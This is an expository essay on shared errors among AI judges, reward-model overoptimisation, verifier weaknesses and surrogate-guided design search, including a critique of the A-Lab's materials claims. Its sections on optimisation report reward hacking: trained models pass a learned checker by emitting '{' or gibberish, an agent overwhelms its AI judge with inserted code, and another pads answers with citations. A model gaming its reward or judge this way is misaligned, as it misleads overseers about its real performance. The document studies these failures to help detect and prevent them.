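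Even a complete table of correlations between pairs does not determine how often a whole panel fails, as a small example shows. Three judges answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

| | Judge A wrong on | Judge B wrong on | Judge C wrong on | Majority right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Second panel | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 4 |

In both panels, every pair of models shares exactly one error, as independence predicts, so both panels have three effective votes. But the first panel's majority is right on three questions, while the second's is right on only one. Every model in the first panel is also wrong on question 1, while the second panel has no question that every model gets wrong.

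Chen measured such unanimous failures on a larger scale. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted unanimous failure on about 2%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

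If some errors are common to the whole panel, one might hope to detect them by studying the judges' scores closely enough. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions. They write the score that judge *j* gives an answer as

*r*_j = *q* + *b*_j + *e*_j

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *b*_j is the judge's general leniency on that prompt, and *e*_j is its error on that answer. Let *h* be any function of the answers that averages zero. If we add *h* to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the two changes cancel, so every score stays the same even though the true quality is different.

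For example, suppose three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 9. Its true quality may be 8, with errors of 0, −1 and +1. Or it may be 5, with errors of +3, +2 and +4, because all three judges added three points for sounding confident. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases. Because *h* averages zero, the second explanation also requires them to underrate other answers, perhaps more cautious ones, so adjusting the panel's overall severity would not correct the error.

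Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. If each judge's error is a shared part *c* plus an independent part *u*, a panel of *J* judges has

- error variance Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*
- expected disagreement Var(*u*)·(*J* − 1)/*J*.

The shared part does not appear in the second expression. If both variances are 1, increasing the panel from four judges to 100 lowers its error variance from 1.25 to 1.01, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.

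Gun's study of company reports is a real example. The four models read passages from the main body of each report and from any loan contracts attached to it. Gun first counted only the limits they found in the main body, then added those from the contracts. Adding the contracts raised the share of reports with a limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, and the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s fell from about 13 points to under 8. The rate at which any two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points, so it would not have revealed how much the choice of counting rule mattered.

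More sophisticated ways of combining votes have the same limit. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree, assuming their errors are independent given the right answer. In Kohli's test on MNLI, it scored slightly lower than a plain majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires labels, raised the majority's score by only 0.2 points.

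An outside measurement can expose an error that the models on a panel share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more than 10,000 gradings, far more than its medical experts could have done. The three models agreed closely, but 300 expert scores showed that the jury was consistently stricter than the experts. The researchers then used those scores to recalibrate the jury.

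The outside measurement must be sound. Afrin and Shihab show that if a team uses a stronger model as its reference, that model's random errors will look like an error shared by every judge on the panel.

### Catching contradictions without labels

Logic provides some information from outside the panel. Gorbett and colleagues use it to count some shared errors without labels, by checking pairs of opposite claims.

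Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The check finds these six contradictions, which proves that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. It misses the other four because both models reject the true claim, which leaves no contradiction to detect.

How many shared errors the check finds depends heavily on the models' answering habits. In the models' written answers, contradictions made up 71–98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. But the models were biased towards answering "yes", which made them more likely to accept both claims. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the range was 30–78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5–77%.

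A low count is therefore ambiguous. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently could bring the count close to zero without correcting any false beliefs, since the model would reject the true claim whenever it accepted the false one.

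## What happens when a system is optimised against its oracle?

Optimising a system against an oracle favours outputs that the oracle overrates, even if the oracle's errors were unrelated to the system's at the start. The score keeps rising while true quality rises more slowly, and in many experiments quality eventually falls. Averaging several reward models delays this but doesn't prevent it, because optimisation exploits the errors they share. Rewards from running a program or checking a proof are more reliable under optimisation, as long as the check covers everything that matters.

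### The best of 100 answers

The simplest way to optimise against an oracle is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the user gets the one that the oracle scores highest. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one point, and the oracle's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

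The score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the score's standard deviation is √2 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 points above average. Because quality and error have equal spread, they contribute equally to this lead: the winner is about 1.77 points better than average, and the other 1.77 points are error.

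| Candidates (N) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The share of the winner's advantage that comes from the oracle's errors equals the error variance divided by the total variance of the score. If the standard deviation of the errors were half that of true quality, the share would be 20%.

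For large N, the expected maximum approaches √(2 log N) standard deviations, where log is the natural logarithm. Both the real gain and the overstatement therefore grow very slowly. Increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, adds less than one point of quality. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit of the same order for panels of judges whose errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any general leniency, the expected overstatement is at most √(2*v* log N), where *v* measures the spread of the panel's average error.

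Selection also creates a dependence between the oracle's error and the quality of the answer, which are unrelated across all the candidates. An answer's score is the sum of its quality and the oracle's error, so among winners with the same score, the worst answers must have the largest errors.

The effect is clearest with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and the oracle has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10. If the model retries until an answer passes, that answer is correct only about 9% of the time. The oracle has accepted every final answer, including the wrong ones, so *f* is 1 on these answers, and running the same oracle on them again would provide no further evidence that they are correct.

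### Rare but very large errors

When the oracle's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, more optimisation always helps a little. This can fail if the oracle occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose everything is as before, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault in the oracle, which adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. With 10 candidates the fault rarely occurs, and the winner's average quality is still 1.08. With 100 candidates it is 1.60. With 1,000, at least one candidate triggers the fault 63% of the time, and the winner's average quality drops to 0.84. With 10,000, several candidates usually get a bonus, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Its score is about 900 points, but it is no better than a random answer.

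*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general result about heavy-tailed errors. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. The paper proves that, with such errors, some models can achieve arbitrarily high scores while their true quality stays about the same as before training, even when training penalises moving far from the original model. It doesn't prove that training will find such a model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the same kind of training does raise true quality.

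In both the example and the theorem, the gain disappears but quality doesn't fall below its starting point. Quality can fall below that point only if the outputs that the oracle overrates are worse than average. For example, a reward model that has learned to associate length with quality may reward answers that are far too long.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the score given by the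 proxy kept rising, but the score given by the gold model rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the optimised model divided by its probability under the original. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, the ratio is 2 and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates.

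Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score *R*, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α mainly sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 150 candidates. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

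Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They also found that:

- β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could withstand more optimisation.
- More training data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
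- When they optimised a language model five times as large, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so the measure cannot compare different methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to *extremal* errors, which arise when optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would only slow the score's rise.

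They found no simple law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The reasoning is similar to the best-of-N derivation. A set of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different answers, so in this model even an ideal method can do no better than pick the best one. The expected maximum of 2*M* normal draws grows as √(log *M*). Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimisation has no more information to use and may only exploit the proxy's errors.

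Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while √*M* explained 80.3%. Log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. A team with a fixed set of labels should therefore limit how far it optimises, since even a large increase in data allows only slightly more optimisation.

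### The gold model is also a learned oracle

The gold model makes these experiments practical because it can label as many pairs as the researchers want, score all 60,000 candidates for a prompt, and always give the same score to the same input. The experiment treats the gold score as the truth, so the researchers also know the proxy's exact error on every output.

However, the gold model was itself trained to predict human preferences, and it makes mistakes. Suppose its score is human-judged quality plus an error *g*, and the proxy's score is the gold score plus a further error *e*. The experiment measures what optimisation does to *e*, but it can't detect *g* because both scores include it. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, the proxy will learn from its labels to overrate them too. Optimisation will then make the answers longer and both scores will rise, even if people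 like the answers less.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Aouad and colleagues used gold and proxy models from different developers, which may reduce this correlation, but they too leave tests with human preferences to future work.

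A fall in the gold score is therefore better evidence than a continued rise. A fall occurs despite what the two models have in common, so it probably reflects a real problem, although the gold model may also be unreliable on such unusual outputs. If the gold score keeps rising, the answers may be improving, or optimisation may be exploiting an error both models share. The gold curve probably also overstates how far one can safely optimise.

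In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) measured gains in human ratings instead. They reweighted a fixed set of items towards those with high proxy scores and found that the gain was close to *A*√*K* + *BK*. This is the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, because *d* is √*K*. *A* depends on how well the proxy's scores match human ratings on average, and *B* is negative if the gain is starting to level off. They estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the items, and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately with both than with *A* alone.

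This supports the early part of the curve but not the peak or the fall. Choi and colleagues checked KL divergences only up to 0.10, though even choosing the better of two answers can reach 0.19. In a test with actual training, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence, and the gain was measured with another reward model.

### When an AI judge has the final word

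Many studies measure the result of optimisation with a strong AI judge instead of a gold reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with human judgment. When people supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the optimised models improved and then got worse. When GPT-4 supplied both, using a single prompt, the decline disappeared, although GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. Dubois and colleagues say this would lead to the "false conclusion" that one can keep optimising for much longer. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 sampling well above reinforcement learning, which people preferred.

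A shared error is one possible explanation, but Dubois and colleagues favour another. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than people's, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.35, so they may have produced a reward model with fewer errors to exploit. The decline returned when the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. In human evaluations against the same reference model, a model trained on GPT-4's labels had a win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisier labels. Human ratings of the most heavily optimised models trained on GPT-4's labels would help separate the two explanations.

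An AI judge is more informative if it did not supply the training labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write summaries using methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The win rates rose and then fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

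In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues scored the same optimised models with two evaluators. One was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models used for optimisation. The other was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2's scores showed more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can miss some of the decline when it shares training data with the reward models used for optimisation.

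*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), a study of creative writing, has the same difficulty. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for stories, then trained smaller judges on its labels. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately. But when the judges were used to train writing models, those that answered immediately produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold judge. One reasoning judge also produced a better writing model when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

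This is a useful warning against choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. But the gold judge had also learned to answer immediately and came from the same model family, Qwen3, so it may have favoured writers trained by judges that resembled it. Raychev and colleagues checked with a different and larger Qwen3 model, which preferred the writers trained by immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, about chance. One writer that the gold judge rated highly began 94% of its stories with the same line, which a person reading a few dozen of them would notice.

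### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

One defence is to optimise against the average of several reward models, so that an output can't score well by exploiting just one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this in theory, provided the models' errors average out to zero. Optimising against *n* models then approaches the best achievable result, and the shortfall shrinks as 1/√*n*. If the models share a bias, adding more of them doesn't remove it, and the result approaches that of optimising for the biased average.

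The experiments fit this theory. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles removed the decline almost completely, even in long training runs with 25% of the labels wrong. But that study used a synthetic gold model, so it could not detect errors that the ensemble shared with the gold model.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got a less favourable result. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random starting point and sample of text, and made five reward models from each. In one test of best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five reward models reached 87.3% when built on the same base model and 90% when built on five different ones. These figures come from the evaluator trained on the same data as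 the ensembles, though PaLM 2's ratings also favoured the ensembles.

All the ensemble members nevertheless rewarded some of the same bad habits:

- About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were in list form. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were.
- Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
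- Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Another idea is to subtract a penalty when the reward models disagree, though disagreement can't reveal errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such penalties made little difference, and that a plain average usually did about as well as any other rule. They suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for familiar outputs but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all members can make the same mistake. Optimisation tends to produce these unfamiliar outputs.

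In Afrin and Shihab's test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Penalising disagreement between the judges raised the panel's figure to 10.8%, or one more problem. The differences between methods are uncertain because so few of the selected answers were correct, but every method failed on most of the problems for which a correct answer was available.

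Penalising KL divergence is also a limited remedy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. A more direct remedy is to pause training, collect new labels on current outputs, and retrain the proxy. The new labels cover the kinds of outputs on which the old proxy had become unreliable. If α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that doing this *k* times raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*.

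### Rewards checked by execution or proof

Developers train most reasoning models with rewards from a program that checks each answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. These programs make mistakes, but random mistakes do little harm. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, training still worked when the researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, although it failed at 50%. In another, models learned, if more slowly or less well, as long as the checker accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. They learned nothing when it accepted both equally often, and collapsed when it accepted wrong answers more often.

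Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small language model trained to check mathematics answers. The checker was accurate on a fixed test, but the model being trained against it learned to pass by writing a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text. The checker's reward rose while the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments did not, and training eventually collapsed. GPT-4o was an adequate final measure here because it did not share the checker's error. Training with a rule-based checker remained stable in the same experiment.

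Current AI agents have exploited similar weaknesses. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, combines exact checks with an AI judge. When its developers used this verifier for training, the agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass actions it should have failed. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output, but they had to notice the problem first, and inserted code is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong answer.

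*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) avoids the problem of the gold model by using tasks for which a program can compute the exact reward. The researchers weakened the verifier in seven ways. One weakened verifier checked only for sufficiency, and the model learned to pad its answers with extra citations, as the researchers had predicted. Training with this verifier produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A standard overall measure of accuracy did not reveal the padding. Because the final measure was exact, the result can't be due to an error it shares with the verifier.

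Unit tests are less complete than that exact reward. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that they can accept faulty programs and reject correct ones, which matters when a model writes thousands of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that extra attempts eventually stop helping because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a false pass does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. Weak models therefore can't match strong ones just by trying more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms on three more demanding sets of programming tasks that a model's accuracy on a single attempt is closely related to its false-positive rate.

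A formal proof checker is stricter, because it verifies every step of an argument instead of trying some examples. Apart from faults in the checker itself, *f* is zero for the theorem as written, so more attempts can't produce a false proof that passes. The remaining risk is in translating the problem into formal language, and someone still has to check that the theorem matches the original problem. If the same model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and the reward depends only on whether the proof passes, training can favour mistranslations that are easier to prove.

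## Can a surrogate grade the designs it helped to find?

A surrogate can help choose which designs to measure, but its scores for the chosen designs are weak evidence that they are good. A search favours designs that the surrogate scores too highly, even if the surrogate is accurate on average. The remedy is to measure the chosen designs and interpret the results in a way that doesn't depend on the surrogate's predictions.

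### Searching for crashes

Engineers who test driver-assistance systems often use a surrogate to choose the tests and a full simulator to determine the results. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin et al., 2023) describes such a method for testing an emergency-braking system that should stop a car when a pedestrian steps into the road. One simulation takes about 1.2 minutes. The scenarios vary in the car's speed, the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, the weather, and the shape of the road. After a first batch of simulations, the method fits a decision tree, which uses simple rules to divide the scenarios into regions. It then searches for new scenarios in the regions where failures seem most likely, simulates them, and refits the tree.

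In 24 hours, this search found 731 distinct scenarios in which the car hit the pedestrian at high speed, compared with 411 for the same search without the tree. When other researchers repeated the experiment on an automated parking system, they found 1,733 with the tree and 639 without it. These counts are generous because two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in even one input value. Many may be the same failure with the pedestrian a few centimetres further along.

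As in the satellite tests, a poor surrogate could not have added false failures to the count, because the full simulator decided every result. The count still depends on how the engineers define a failure. In the original braking study, some of the "failures" were pedestrians walking into the side of the car. Nejati and colleagues also describe a testing competition that included Menghi and colleagues' satellite-testing tool. In 2020, the tool found a violation of one requirement on the first simulation in all 50 trials, because somebody had written two terms of the requirement in the wrong order. After the team corrected the requirement and lengthened the simulations, the tool found no violation in 2021 or 2022.

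A failure can also be real without revealing a fault. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* gives the example of an autopilot that must reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. It fails if the test points the aircraft's nose down and keeps the engine at low power, but no autopilot could pass that test.

A search that finds no failures proves much less, since the tree may have wrongly classified some conditions, such as foggy bends, as safe. Even a thousand simulations without a failure don't justify the rule-of-three limit on the failure rate if they were chosen this way, because that rule assumes random tests. Engineers who want such a limit need to run a separate random sample on the full simulator.

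Some methods rely more on the surrogate. Of the 14 that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, three use a surrogate to discard unpromising tests before simulation. Four use several surrogates and run the simulator only if the predictions differ too much, so these methods will miss any error that the surrogates share.

### A high R² and the worst possible choice

People who design materials, molecules or neural networks use surrogates in much the same way, but they are looking for the best candidate and often want to report how good it is. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) work out when a prediction can replace a measurement in such a search.

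Developers usually judge a surrogate by *R²*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's total squared error to the total squared deviation of the true values from their mean. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0.

Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still choose the worst candidate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 designs are worth 1 point and the rest are worth nothing. The surrogate is exactly right about 999 designs but predicts 1.1 for one of the worthless ones. Its total squared error is 1.21 and the total variation is 250, so R² is 0.995. But the worthless design has the highest prediction, so the search selects it.

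A surrogate can also have a poor R² and still choose the better design. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, yet the surrogate chooses the right one. R² averages over all the candidates, while a search uses only the top of the ranking. Selection favors candidates that the surrogate overestimates, so those errors are concentrated there, as they are in best-of-N sampling.

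### Predictions that count as measurements

Ma and Zhao's solution is to use predictions to choose what to try next, and even to help train the next surrogate. Any conclusion about which design is best must rest on real measurements.

Their procedure gives each candidate a confidence interval calculated only from its own measurements. It eliminates a candidate when its whole interval lies below another candidate's, and it declares a winner when only one remains. If there is a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct, there is at least a 95% chance that the declared winner is the true best. A bad surrogate can slow the search, but it can't weaken this guarantee, even if somebody designed it to mislead, because its predictions aren't used to calculate the intervals.

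The guarantee no longer holds if the procedure counts predictions as measurements. Suppose two designs are worth 0 and 10, but the surrogate predicts 10 and 0. In each round, the procedure records both predictions as new measurements. The averages stay at 10 and 0, while the intervals narrow because the number of recorded measurements grows. Once each interval extends less than 5 points either side of its average, the two no longer overlap, and the procedure certifies the worthless design. This happens with probability 1, without any real measurements. It is the same mistake as Roxanne's, since repeating the surrogate's prediction adds no information about the designs.

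The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every procedure that treats predictions this way. It doesn't imply that all real searches, most of which include some measurements, will fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that use real labels to estimate and correct the surrogate's errors.

### Ranking matters more than accuracy

A surrogate that doubles every true value is very inaccurate, but it always picks the best design because it preserves the ranking. Ma and Zhao prove that preserved ranking is the right criterion for choosing. A surrogate's choice is within a tolerance ε of the best in every possible set of candidates if and only if it scores the better of two candidates higher whenever their true values differ by more than ε. Numerical accuracy matters for choosing only because it helps to preserve the order, but it matters in its own right if the team also reports the predicted value.

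Checking each of the surrogate's ranking decisions saves no effort. When measurements are noisy, confirming that the surrogate ordered two close candidates correctly takes about as many measurements as comparing them directly. A team can save effort only by checking a sample of the decisions and then relying on the surrogate for many more.

### Auditing the winners

Even if a surrogate badly over-predicts few candidates in a random sample, the candidate a team selects can be likely to be one of them. Suppose measurements of a random sample show that the surrogate badly over-predicts 1% of candidates, and the team then screens 100 candidates and picks the one with the highest prediction. The chance that at least one of the 100 is badly over-predicted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If badly over-predicted candidates always get the highest predictions, this is also the chance that the team picks one.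 Under the same assumption, the chance is about 10% with 10 candidates and almost 100% with 1,000.

These are upper limits, because a surrogate's worst over-predictions may fall on mediocre candidates that would not be selected even with inflated scores. A random sample can't show whether the errors fall on those candidates or on the ones the search selects.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing winners. In each round, the team draws 100 new candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, and measures only that one. About 300 rounds without a badly over-predicted winner are enough to show that at most 1% of winners are badly over-predicted. For the same assurance, a random audit would have to show that at most about 0.01% of all candidates are badly over-predicted, which would take about 30,000 measurements without finding one.

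A winner can perform as well as predicted even when the surrogate has missed a much better candidate. To check for this, another version of the audit measures the winner and one new random candidate, and counts how often the new candidate is clearly better. Guaranteeing that the surrogate rarely misses a much better candidate takes about 6,000 measurements for sets of 100 candidates and a failure rate of at most 10%. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design could need far fewer in general. In the same experiment, guarantees about the winner's own value took about 250 measurements.

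### Tests with known answers

To test the theory, Ma and Zhao used three tasks in which the true value of every candidate was known. Two involved choosing the settings of a machine-learning model, with 1,152 and 576 combinations. The third was NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 small neural networks with their measured accuracy at classifying images. Ma and Zhao trained 432 surrogates, half on representative candidates and half on only the worse-performing 50% of candidates, because designers often have data only on poor designs.

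The table shows how well two measures ranked the surrogates by real performance, which is how far each surrogate's chosen candidate fell short of the best of 100. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking. This version of the audit compares each winner with a random newcomer.

| Task and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
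| 1,152 settings, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural networks, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

R² was a fair guide on the first task but a poor one on the neural networks, and the R² values gave no sign of the difference. The audit did better throughout, but its highest correlations are partly a result of its design. With many rounds, it simulates the selection it is supposed to predict, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, so the 120-round results are the fairer test.

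Checks on random candidates can mislead. Two of the surrogates, both linear models built with the same recipe and the same kind of training data, badly over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. Yet when each chose from 1,000 candidates, the first never picked a badly over-predicted one and the second always did. An audit therefore applies only to the surrogate tested, and a team needs a new audit after retraining the surrogate or changing how candidates are generated.

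On the first task, a search guided by a good surrogate reached the target quality after 94 real evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. A surrogate trained on the worse half slowed the search, but the recommendations remained sound because they were based on measured candidates. When the researchers instead trusted that surrogate's prediction, it predicted a score of 0.43 for a design that scored 0.34.

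How many measurements a surrogate saves depends on the goal. If a team must certify the best item on a fixed list, and the candidates have no known relation to one another, a surrogate can't reduce the number of measurements, because every item must be measured at least once. An audit of 120 rounds takes 240 measurements, so a team with only 576 candidates might reasonably measure them all. On the 1,152 settings, certifying a choice within 5% of the range took an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations, while the search without a certificate used 340.

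Surrogates help much more when the goal is to produce any design above a quality threshold. On the neural networks, an audited surrogate found designs in the top 1% with one twenty-fifth as many evaluations as random sampling. With training and auditing included, the reduction was 14-fold for 100 designs and sixfold for 25. A smarter search without a surrogate could narrow that gap.

Ma and Zhao state two main limits. Their guarantees apply to choosing one item from a set, including a set of finished control policies, but not to improving a policy step by step, where an early error can affect later decisions. The guarantee behind the large savings covers the value of the chosen design, but not how far that design might fall short of the best one available. None of the three tasks involved a laboratory experiment, where interpreting the measurement can also be difficult.

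### Predicted crystals in a robot laboratory

Researchers predict whether a crystal is stable by calculating its energy with density functional theory, an approximate method from quantum physics. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed for these predictions, and Google DeepMind's GNoME project reported up to 2.2 million new stable crystals.

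The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, was built to make predicted materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe its work in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The team chose targets that were calculated to be stable or nearly stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models interpreted the scattering patterns. The original article reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

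The X-ray measurements were real, but their interpretation depended partly on the predictions. The laboratory had no measured pattern for any target, so the team simulated each one from the target's predicted crystal structure. The team therefore used the same prediction to help select the target and to define success in the software.

The predictions also didn't account for *disordered* crystals, in which two elements share the same positions at random. Many real crystals are disordered, but the databases describe *ordered* ones, in which each element has its own positions. Standard calculations can't represent shared positions because they can't use a fraction of an atom. The disordered version of a predicted crystal may be a known material with almost the same X-ray pattern.

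Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, they found

- 24 with no evidence of the predicted order
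- 18 with such a poor match between the model and the data that it proved nothing
- eight for which the team had used a different structure from the predicted one
- three that were already in the standard database of known crystals.

Some products had more than one of these problems, and only one of the 36 had none.

For example, the predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked that peak and fitted a well-known mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns, so the measurement could hardly distinguish them. The disordered form is related to Naples yellow, an ancient pigment.

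Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 to an earlier version of this criticism. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

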